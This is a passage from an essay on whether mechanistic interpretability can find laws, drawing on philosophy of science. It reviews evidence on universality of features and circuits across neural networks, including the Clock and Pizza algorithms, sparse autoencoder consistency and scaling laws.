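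Hempel and Oppenheim tried to exclude statements like the one about apples by requiring that a fundamental law mention no particular object. They did allow laws about particular objects, such as a law of falling bodies on the moon, if these follow from fundamental laws. But an invented word can get around the requirement. If "ferple" means anything that is either an apple in the basket or a sample of ferric oxide, which is red, then "Everything ferple is red" is true and doesn't mention the basket. To prevent this, they restricted fundamental laws to "purely qualitative" terms, but admitted that they could not define that phrase precisely.

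David Lewis approached the problem differently in *Counterfactuals* (1973). We can organise truths about the world into many different systems of axioms and their consequences. Some systems are simple but leave most things out, while others are very informative but so long that they are little better than lists. According to Lewis, the laws are the generalisations that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. The generalisation about the apples would not be a law, because an extra axiom about one basket would add very little information. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't make laws mysterious, but people may disagree about how to measure simplicity.

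James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) is closer to the way scientists run experiments. Woodward asks whether a relationship keeps holding when someone intervenes, which means changing one thing without disturbing anything else that could affect the result. If we double the pull on a spring, for example, it stretches twice as far. This relationship fails if we pull too hard, but it still explains how far the spring stretches within its normal range. The same test shows why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. Cutting the pole in half shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on it doesn't change the pole's height.

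Because Woodward's invariance comes in degrees, a generalisation about networks might be useful for explaining them even if it has exceptions. Hempel and Oppenheim were stricter and thought a law has to be true, however good the evidence for it once looked. Their example is Bode's formula from the 1770s for the planets' distances from the sun. The formula fitted Uranus well when astronomers discovered it in 1781. But Neptune, which they found in 1846, is about 30 times as far from the sun as the earth is, and the formula puts it at nearly 39 times. On Hempel and Oppenheim's view, the formula had never been a law. A pattern that holds in the first few networks anyone examines, and then in a new one, could likewise fail in a later one.

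### Accidents of evolution and accidents of training

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995), the philosopher John Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own. In his view, true generalisations about living things either follow from mathematics, physics and chemistry, or describe results of evolution that could have been different. An example of the second kind is Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two copies of a gene goes to half of its sperm or eggs. The rule depends on a process of cell division that evolved, and it has exceptions. Some male mice pass one variant of a chromosome to more than 90% of their offspring.

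Generalisations about the insides of networks look vulnerable to the same argument. They seem to depend on choices that people made about at least three things:

- **Architecture.** InceptionV1 can use one curve detector for the whole picture because its designers made it apply the same weights at every position. A network without this arrangement would have to learn a separate detector for each place.
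- **Data.** InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to dogs. The standard set of photographs for training such networks has 1,000 labels, and more than 100 of them are breeds of dog.
- **Optimiser**, the rule for changing the weights. In Nanda's experiments, grokking occurred only with weight decay or something similar.

Beatty also had a stronger kind of accident in mind, in which evolution could have produced different results even from the same conditions. For networks, the equivalent is the random numbers that training starts with. Nanda's network uses frequency 14 and not 15, although the two are equally good for the task. Training it again from different random numbers would probably lead it to use other frequencies.

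Biologists can rerun evolution only in special cases, such as bacteria in flasks, but researchers can retrain a small network hundreds of times, changing one choice each time. They can then find out which facts about the network are accidents and what those accidents depend on.

Elliott Sober replied to Beatty in 1997 that if a generalisation holds only under certain conditions, we can include those conditions in the statement. "Networks form curve detectors" may be an accident of training, but "networks with this architecture, this kind of data and this optimiser form curve detectors" would not depend on which networks people happen to build. A statement that also specified the order of the training photographs and every starting weight would have no exceptions, but it would be useless because it would cover only exact copies of one network. To find something worth calling a law, researchers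 need to learn which conditions matter so that they can leave out the rest.

Sandra Mitchell, another philosopher of biology, questioned the sharp line between laws and accidents. In works from 1997 onwards, she argued that even the laws of physics depend on conditions, some of which the early universe may have settled. Those conditions are extremely stable. The conditions behind Mendel's rule are less stable, and the contents of someone's pocket can change within minutes. Mitchell would ask how stable a generalisation is and when people can rely on it. This seems the most useful way to think about networks, although stability is awkward to apply to them because engineers can change the standard architecture within a few years.

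### Testing three statements about networks

These accounts of law give quite different results for a description of one circuit, a generalisation about many networks, and a theorem about training:

| Test | An arc of weights makes this neuron in InceptionV1 detect curves | Vision networks form curve detectors | Gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for counterfactuals | Yes, about new pictures and altered weights | Yes, if it holds for networks nobody has trained yet | Yes, where its assumptions hold |
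| A place in Lewis's best system | Too narrow | Possible, if it follows from something broader | Adds no information about the actual world |
| Invariance under intervention | Over many pictures and some changes to the weights | Over an unknown range of architectures and data | Complete |
| Stability, in Mitchell's sense | Until someone retrains the network | As long as people train similar networks on similar pictures | Complete |

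Unlike the statement about apples, which is also about a particular thing, the description of one circuit supports many counterfactuals, such as what would happen if an experimenter rotated the arc of weights. Researchers can therefore predict and control a circuit without knowing whether any other network has one like it, which is the main reason to doubt that interpretability needs laws.

The claim "Vision networks form curve detectors" could turn out to be anything from an accident to a law. It is too vague as stated, because a network trained only on pictures of vertical stripes would have no use for a curve detector. Even if every network examined so far contains curve detectors, those networks may have learned from similar photographs. A better test is to vary the data and the architecture deliberately and record where the detectors stop appearing. The claim also describes an effect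 in Cummins's sense. If a broader principle about photographs and training implied it, it would be a derived law, like Galileo's. Otherwise, it would be more like Mendel's rule before anyone understood cell division.

The theorem raises a different problem, which is whether a mathematical truth can be a law of nature. Take the simplest possible case, a network with a single weight $w$ whose error is $2w^2$. The gradient is $4w$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

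$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 4\eta w = (1 - 4\eta)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ the weight shrinks from 1 to 0.6, and the error falls from 2 to 0.72. With $\eta = 0.6$ the weight jumps to −1.4, and the error rises to 3.92. In general, if the curvature of the error is never more than $K$, any step size below $2/K$ reduces the error, unless the gradient is already zero. Here $K$ is 4, so the limit is 0.5.

This theorem would be an odd law of nature, because no experiment could refute it and it would be equally true in a universe with different physics. Lewis measured the strength of a system by how much information it contains about the actual world, and a theorem alone contains none. Hempel and Oppenheim counted general truths of logic as lawlike sentences, but they wanted the laws in an explanation, taken together, to have factual content. So "the error fell because the step size was below the limit"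 would not satisfy them if the theorem were its only law. It would also need an empirical generalisation, such as that the curvature stays below a certain value in all networks of a certain kind.

Such a generalisation may well be false. In networks that cut off negative values at zero, a small change in a weight can make the gradient jump, so there may be no value of $K$ that applies everywhere. Researchers then have to test by experiment how closely real training matches the case in the theorem. Biologists are in a similar position with the Hardy–Weinberg principle, which gives the proportions of genetic types in a population that mates at random without selection. If 60% of the copies of a gene are of one type and 40% of another, then 36% of individuals have two of the first, 16% have two of the second and 48% have one of each. These proportions follow by arithmetic, but biologists can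 learn a lot from whether a real population matches them. So a theorem can help to explain what a network does if someone has checked that it applies, but on Hempel and Oppenheim's account it can't replace an empirical law.

### Why philosophers put interpretability on the side of mechanism

Kästner and Crook think that researchers should study sufficiently complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. They say biologists find mechanisms by dividing a behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition), assigning each function to a part of the system (localisation), and rebuilding the system to check that the account works (recomposition). Their main example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where researchers did the recomposition by building a circuit by hand. The original circuit contains more than 50,000 weights and constants, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

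Another of their examples shows that knowing a mechanism can help explain and predict failures, rather than just list them. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new pictures.

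Kästner and Crook say they want "generalisable insights", but they mostly mean insights that apply to new inputs to the same system. A law would also have to apply to other systems. They do expect some findings to transfer between models, and they cite a principle proposed by Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems that can do complex tasks efficiently tend to work in similar ways. That principle, if true, looks a lot like a law. Kästner and Crook can argue for studying mechanisms without it, but their hope of reusing the results depends on it.

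In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism to image-recognition networks. The starting conditions are the trained weights and a picture. The activities are multiplying, adding, setting negative values to zero and pooling the results, and the final output is a probability for each label. Rabiza also considers whether a network is a genuine mechanism. A strict mechanist would want the physical details, but a network is a mathematical description that can run on many kinds of hardware.

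Rabiza answers that explanations of networks are "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out some of the physical structure. This seems right for most purposes. Someone who wants to know why CLIP confuses apples with phones does not need to know which chip it ran on, although the chip would matter in explaining why a self-driving car reacted too slowly. Rabiza adds that mechanistic explanations can reveal some rules that apply across models, so explaining by mechanism does not mean giving up generality.

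Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability in a way that excludes explanations by general laws, such as a linguist's appeal to a universal grammar. Under their definition, an explanation must trace causes step by step, concern the model and not the software around it, refer to real entities, and be falsifiable. They also list lawfulness among the virtues of a good explanation, which is compatible with the definition if a researcher traces a mechanism first and then prefers the account that fits known general principles. But someone who derived the existence of curve detectors from a theory of photographs and training, without tracing a circuit, would not be doing mechanistic interpretability by this definition. Whether the field can discover laws therefore depends partly on how people define it.

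### Whether a law is just a very general mechanism

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, reject the choice between laws and mechanisms. They propose "mechanistic world models", AI systems that would organise what they learn around reusable mechanisms in order to make scientific discoveries. They define a mechanism roughly as a pair

$$m = (\mathcal{V}, f),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the entities and their properties, and $f$ describes the activities that change them. Scientific laws are then simply mechanisms with exceptionally broad scope.

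This works quite well for curve detectors. A researcher could start with one circuit, then find the same arrangement in ten networks and later in a thousand, and the description would remain the same kind of description throughout. It also fits Mitchell's view that lawfulness is a matter of degree.

It works much less well for the conservation of energy. This law rules out perpetual motion machines without describing any machine's parts or how they interact, and countless different choices of $f$ would obey it. The law constrains all mechanisms, but that generality doesn't make it a mechanism.

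The flagpole example is also a problem for this definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, and let $f$ calculate the height of the pole. This has the right mathematical form, but the shadow does not produce the pole. Posner and colleagues can exclude the example because they say that a mechanism generates what we observe, but the exclusion then depends on the idea of generating, which $\mathcal{V}$ and $f$ do not capture. Hochstein reports a related worry among philosophers that if the definition of a mechanism is broad enough to cover everything, calling something a mechanism explains nothing. The proposal may be a sensible way to store knowledge in an AI system, but as an account of laws it leaves out the organised parts that made mechanisms different from laws in the first place.

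Posner and colleagues also discuss whether a network trained on scientific data might learn a law of physics or biology that researchers could then extract through interpretability. The results so far are mixed. Researchers have found features in protein models that correspond to known biological concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. But Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the orbits of planets, and the networks predicted the paths accurately without learning Newton's mechanics. Even a perfect explanation of such a network could be quite misleading about planets. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*".

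### Marr's three levels

Some of the apparent conflict between laws and mechanisms may come from people asking questions at different levels. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand anything that processes information:

| Level | Question | Answer for the network that adds on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why is that appropriate? | Sums modulo 113, because that is the task |
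| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | It turns numbers into angles and combines them |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Multiplications and additions on a computer chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level because it concerns whether an explanation matches the network's own steps. Researchers already know nearly everything about how a network is built from arithmetic, so most of what they discover about mechanisms is also at the algorithmic level.

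General statements are easier to find at the other two levels. All units in a layer follow the same arithmetic rule. At the computational level, some facts about a task hold for every system that performs it. For example, a symmetry in modular addition makes the frequencies 14 and 15 equally good for any network that performs it, so we can tell that the choice between them is arbitrary without inspecting a network.

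Marr gave a similar reason for starting with the computation. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Once we know from aerodynamics what any wing has to do, the shape of a feather makes sense. Some neuroscientists explain circuits in this way. According to Hochstein, Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that they sometimes explain a circuit's behaviour by showing that it is an efficient way to encode information, without dividing the circuit into parts. Her critics reply that such explanations are still mechanistic, but very abstract.

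All three of Marr's levels describe a finished device. A complete account of the adding network at those levels would include its circles, its key frequencies and each multiplication on the chip, but not the weight decay that led it to stop relying on memorised answers. Researchers have to study training to explain that change.

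## Whether the same features and circuits recur in different networks

Nanda and colleagues explained how one network uses circles and key frequencies to do modular addition. Their explanation may apply only partly, or not at all, to a second network trained on the same task. If nothing usually carries over between networks, each finding in interpretability describes a single network, and researchers have to start again with each new model.

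Olah and colleagues imagine a biology in which every species has cells with completely different organelles and proteins, so biologists might study only the cells of a few important species. They also consider the opposite extreme, a "periodic table" that covers every network, and cases in between, where some lessons transfer from one network to another and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

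"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" tentatively supports universality but calls its evidence anecdotal. It reports finding curve detectors in four image networks with different architectures, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. A couple of simple features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the usual ImageNet photographs. The paper leaves open whether these features are typical.

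They said that better evidence would require researchers to establish what a feature detects in several networks, and then to show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features in each one. The first step is needed because two neurons that respond to the same pictures may still detect different things. For example, a detector for fur and one for dogs' bodies would both respond to most photographs of dogs.

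### Four kinds of sameness

*What, Where, and How*, a 2026 study of models that process computer code, points out that researchers mostly treat universality as a yes-or-no question. *What, Where, and How* (2026) splits it into several questions, which turn out to have different answers. For networks in general, at least four things could recur:

| What recurs | When two networks are alike | Example from modular addition |
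|---|---|---|
| Geometry | They arrange the same inputs in the same pattern | Both place the numbers on a circle |
| Features | They represent the same properties | Both use frequency 14 |
| Circuits | Similar weights connect the same features | Both combine their frequency-14 values through matching connections |
| Algorithm | They go through the same steps | Both turn numbers into angles and combine the angles |

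Two networks can be alike in one of these ways but not another. For example, both could place the numbers on a circle but then do different things with them, or both could follow the same steps but use different frequencies.

### One algorithm with different ingredients

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the idea on a family of tasks from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as one operation in the set, and each can be undone by an operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group. Given two of these shuffles, the networks were trained to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Modular addition is the same kind of task, with turns of a clock hand instead of shuffles.

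Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all these tasks by multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every operation $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Such an assignment is called a representation. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

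$$\text{score}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If $c$ is correct, the last matrix undoes the first two and the score is as high as it can be. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is Nanda's formula apart from the factor of 2.

Most groups have several representations to choose from. The "sign" representation of the card shuffles assigns 1 to a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Multiplying two signs gives the sign of the combined shuffle, which narrows 120 possible answers to 60. The "standard" representation has a different 4 × 4 matrix for every shuffle, so it can identify the answer on its own.

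Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, starting each from four different sets of random weights, and found their algorithm in all of them. But 50 networks trained on the five-card shuffles did not all use the same representations. Most used two, typically sign and standard, while others used more or different ones. The researchers had expected networks to learn the smallest representations sufficient for the task, but many learned larger ones. The networks also learned representations in different orders, although sign consistently came first.

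Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. It was evidence against strong universality, the claim that the same features and circuits form in every similarly trained network. They still saw promise in a periodic table, since every network trained on a group uses representations from that group's fixed list. Researchers would still have to analyse each network to find out which representations it uses.

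Researchers soon disputed even the shared algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained to combine two shuffles of five or six cards, and concluded that the networks use cosets, which are certain subsets of a group. With five cards, one coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves the third card to fifth place, the combined shuffle must move the top card to fifth place, so only 24 answers remain. Similar reasoning about the other cards identifies the combined shuffle.

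Stander and colleagues also noticed that parts of their network concentrated on particular representations, but they came to think this had a different explanation. They advised treating any proposed mechanism as a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then tried to reconcile the two accounts. It judged each explanation by turning it into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Such a proof can always be made by checking every input, but a good explanation should allow a shorter one. The paper's own explanation guaranteed higher accuracy with shorter proofs than the earlier ones, and was presented as a step towards unifying them. So Chughtai and colleagues may well have been right that the networks had something in common without describing it quite correctly.

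### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) challenged universality more directly in *The Clock and the Pizza*, arguing that networks trained on the same sums can use different algorithms. They called Nanda's method of adding angles the Clock, and described a second method, the Pizza.

The Pizza is easiest to see on a clock face. The point halfway between 1 and 3, which add up to 4, lies on the line through 2, the centre and 8. Other pairs that add up to 4 modulo 12, such as 12 and 4 or 6 and 10, have halfway points on the same line, while pairs with a different total have theirs on a different line. A network can therefore work out the total from which line, or slice of the pizza, contains the halfway point.

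This method has a weakness. The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. In the formulas for the scores, the weakness appears as an extra factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

On the clock face, the extra factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and 0 for 5 and 11, which are opposite each other. A network can compensate for the zeros by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another. The Pizza's advantage is that it avoids the multiplication that the Clock requires. It needs only absolute values, which units that cut off at zero can easily produce.

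Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which ignores the input. In the network with constant attention, the score for the correct answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The scores of the network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence. When the researchers blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions, they found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other.

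Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. The others used lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

At that point universality looked doubtful even at the level of algorithms, and even for a task as simple as modular addition. Later studies reversed much of this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14,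 and the second allows 4, 9 and 14, so the number must be 14.

A prime number such as 59 has no divisors to provide exact clues of this kind. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use approximate clues instead. Each neuron fires for a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer. In Nanda's network, for example, frequency 14 barely separated 17 from 25, but the other frequencies ruled out 25.

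McCracken and colleagues tested predictions of this account. It implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matched their counts in networks trained with a wide range of moduli. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which does have divisors, tended to use frequencies that give exact clues. When the researchers replaced neurons with simple waves fitted to them, the answers stayed correct across many training settings, in networks with one to four layers.

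In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. They examined all the neurons for one frequency together, just before negative values were set to zero. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as expected for the Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and found that the two types of attention gave almost indistinguishable results. They think the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

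If they are right, the middle part of Nanda's explanation needs correcting, because the neurons start from a sum of separate waves for the two numbers, and something like a product appears only after the cut-off. The parts about the circles at the start and the cosines in the final scores would still be mostly correct.

One of the four architectures, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, produced the surface of a doughnut rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as support for universality, because the disc is a flattened projection of the doughnut.

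Whether networks that add correctly count as using the same algorithm depends on the level of description, since an abstract enough description fits all of them and a detailed enough one fits only one. McCracken's algorithm is at a useful level in between. It allows for different frequencies and different arithmetic inside the network, but excludes memorising the answers and the programmer's method of adding and then subtracting the modulus. The evidence is still narrow, since the two papers have overlapping authors and their experiments concern modular addition. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that all mathematical groups will show the same pattern, and invite others to test this.

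### Features, and the instruments that find them

Mathematicians can list every representation of a group, but nobody has such a list of the features a language model might use, so researchers have to find the features before they can compare them. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that respond to the same text in separately trained GPT-2 models and found that only a small minority do. But features are often spread across several neurons, so comparing single neurons could miss many features that the models share.

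Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are spread across neurons. This is a second network that learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each pattern of activations in the original model by adding together a few of them. Many researchers hoped that these directions would be the model's own features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features for one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The two researchers found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. Some older types of autoencoder were more consistent between runs than the current type.

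The model was identical each time, so all the disagreement came from the method used to produce the lists. Two lists from different models could therefore disagree even if the models had the same features. Low overlap between models is poor evidence against universality unless it is clearly lower than the overlap between two lists from one model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of this kind is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete inventory of the features a model really uses. That may be enough for engineering, but a theorist looking for the equivalent of chemical elements would need more.

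Another difficulty is that two networks may represent the same features in different directions. Suppose one network represents "car" as the direction (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The directions differ, but rotating the first pair by about 53° gives the second. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features recur in this looser sense. If so, tools based on activations should transfer between networks after a suitable rotation, and tools based on individual weights should transfer less well. The experiments so far agree with both predictions, but only in small models, the largest with about 70 million weights.

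A rotation has to match many features to be strong evidence that two networks share them. Any two perpendicular directions can be rotated onto any other two, so the match between the cars and dogs above proves nothing. A match is stronger evidence if the networks have many features at various angles to one another, because those angles, which a rotation leaves unchanged, must already agree.

### Circuits in language models

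Research on circuits in language models shows more agreement about when circuits form than about which parts they use. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including one that makes verbs agree with their subjects, through the training of the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) reports that the circuits developed in fairly similar ways in models of different sizes.

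In a later study, *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the parts directly in six models with the same architecture. They used sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the model has to identify who receives something. They copied the activations of a set of attention heads from one sentence into another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. If it did so more than 90% of the time, they counted the set as sufficient. In each model, they tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads.

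All six models got at least 98.9% of the answers right. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other five needed two. Those five were trained the same way except for the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. They found similar variation in 30 small networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but ten needed two units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

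Part of this variation may come from the threshold. A pair of heads that succeeds 94% of the time is sufficient at a 90% threshold but not at 95%, so two very similar models can need different numbers of heads. In one language model, the number went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. Two models that both need two heads could also have different circuits, because they could use those heads differently. The safest conclusion is that researchers can't infer a model's circuit from its accuracy, even when they already know the circuit in a model with the same design and training data.

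### Neighbours and distances

Some researchers compare networks by asking whether the networks treat the same things as similar, without looking for features or circuits. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that models' representations become more alike as the models become larger and learn from more data.

Their main measure, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains, is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, we find the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to it in network A, do the same in network B, and count how many appear in both sets. Averaging over $n$ inputs gives

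$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If the three pictures closest to a beagle are a terrier, a wolf and a fox in one network, and a terrier, a wolf and a cat in the other, the overlap for the beagle is 2/3.

This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. If one network put the terrier, wolf and fox at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the beagle, and another put them at 1, 10 and 11, the overlap would still be perfect.

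In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected several measures of similarity between models for chance, which they estimated by shuffling which inputs correspond to which. After this correction, neighbour overlap still increased with model size, but several measures of geometry largely did not. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

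*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached a similar result with 204 pairs of models. Only 5–6% of the original agreement remained when distances also had to agree within a small tolerance. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models by applying different criteria. Whether large models converge therefore depends on how convergence is defined.

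Even if two networks' representations had exactly the same geometry, mechanistic interpretability researchers would still need to compare how the networks compute. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both begin by placing numbers on a circle, and Zhong's team had to examine the later steps to argue that they were different. Similarly, two models may both represent beagles as similar to terriers but arrive at those representations through quite different computations.

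### Why networks might converge

One explanation for convergence is that networks learn structure that was already in their data, which comes from the same world. Photographs contain curves whether they show dogs or kitchens, so curve detectors are useful to a network trained on either.

Changing the training data can test whether networks are alike because of structure in the data or only because people train them on much the same files. Trott cites research by Zhang and colleagues that found similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages. *What, Where, and How* describes related work which found that models reuse circuits for grammar that languages share and use separate components for what is specific to one language. The models are therefore alike where the languages are alike, as we would expect if structure in the data is responsible.

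Cao and Yamins give a different reason. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so systems that succeed at hard tasks should tend to be similar. Few shapes can fly, for example, though almost any shape can sink. If this is right, modular addition is a poor place to look for universality, because such an easy task can be done in many ways. Differences between small networks would then be weak evidence about large ones. Méloux and colleagues found that networks had fewer valid explanations when they learned more logical tasks at once, which mildly supports the principle.

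The results from He are less encouraging for the principle that harder tasks constrain their solutions more. Predicting text is hard, yet language models that do it about equally well use different numbers of attention heads to identify who received an object in a sentence. A defender of the principle could reply that a hard task constrains the model as a whole but lets the details vary. That seems plausible, but it would make the principle much less useful to researchers who study circuits, because they study those details.

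The structure of a task can sometimes explain what recurs in different networks. With addition, $a+b$ equals $b+a$, and it doesn't matter which pair of numbers in a longer sum we add first. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a proof that if a network's internal arrangement of the numbers is continuous and respects these two facts, the numbers must lie along a closed loop. This explains why circles keep turning up in networks that do modular addition. The proof doesn't determine the frequency, so in theory the circle should recur while its frequency can vary, which is roughly what experiments find.

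### What justifies generalising from one model to another

Trott, a cognitive scientist, thinks interpretability lacks principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to others. Researchers in many sciences study a sample to learn about a population. A poll of 1,000 voters, for example, is informative about an election because pollsters know which population they are sampling and take care to make the sample representative.

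Interpretability researchers can't easily do this, because nobody has defined the population. It could be all models with one architecture, all language models that exist, or all that anyone could train. Nobody knows what a representative sample would look like either. Researchers often study GPT-2 and Pythia because they are small and freely available. Trott mentions a similar problem in cognitive science, where psychologists drew conclusions about human minds from samples with too many English speakers from industrialised Western countries.

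A researcher also has to say in what respect a circuit is supposed to recur. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it would be pointless to expect the third head in layer 4 to do the same job in every model. Trott suggests five respects in which circuits might correspond:

- Function: some component in each model does the same job.
- Development: the components appear at a similar stage of training.
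- Position: they are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they have similar weights or occupy a similar region of the space of activations.

Induction heads do well by most of these standards. They are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Juana Pérez" appeared earlier in a text and "Juana" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Juana" and makes "Pérez" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous word. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, always working with one of these previous-word heads. They tend to form at similar stages of training and in similar relative positions.

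Trott thinks the success of induction heads suggests where to look for other components that recur across models. Induction heads operate on tokens, the pieces of text that the model itself processes, and they obviously help predict the next token. Researchers who start from a human concept such as politeness have less reason to expect every model to have a component for it.

Trott tried out the framework on heads that attend to the immediately preceding piece of text. The experiment used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random seeds for each. Trott gave each model passages from ten English stories at 16 points in its training, and measured how much of each head's attention went to the preceding piece.

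In nearly all the models, these heads emerged at about the same point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head across all models and training stages. That figure overstates the consistency a little, because much of the variation is the difference between early training, when no head does this, and late training, when some do. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The position of the heads varied more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes.

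A researcher who has studied this component in one Pythia model can therefore say roughly when it will appear in another, but not exactly where. The result may not extend to models with a different architecture or different training data, because the models studied shared both. Trott also warns that a head must attend to the preceding piece of text to have this function, but that attending to it doesn't prove the head has the function.

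Trott expects progress to come from working out how a model's design, including its size and training data, determines which mechanisms it develops. Researchers would then have a reason to expect a circuit in a model nobody had examined, and if the prediction failed, they would learn which part of the design they had misunderstood.

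## Laws of training and scale, and what they leave out

Trott hopes to predict a model's mechanisms from its size and training data, which nobody can do in general yet. But researchers can use size and data to predict how accurately a model will guess the next piece of text, and their formulas are the best-known candidates for laws of deep learning.

### Loss and scale

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 10%, because $e^{-2.3}$ is about 0.10.

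To find out how loss depends on scale, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted three power laws:

$$L(N) = \Big(\frac{N_c}{N}\Big)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \Big(\frac{D_c}{D}\Big)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = \Big(\frac{C_c}{C}\Big)^{0.050}.$$

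Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the compute, or the amount of arithmetic used in training. Each formula applies when its quantity is the only one limiting the model's performance.

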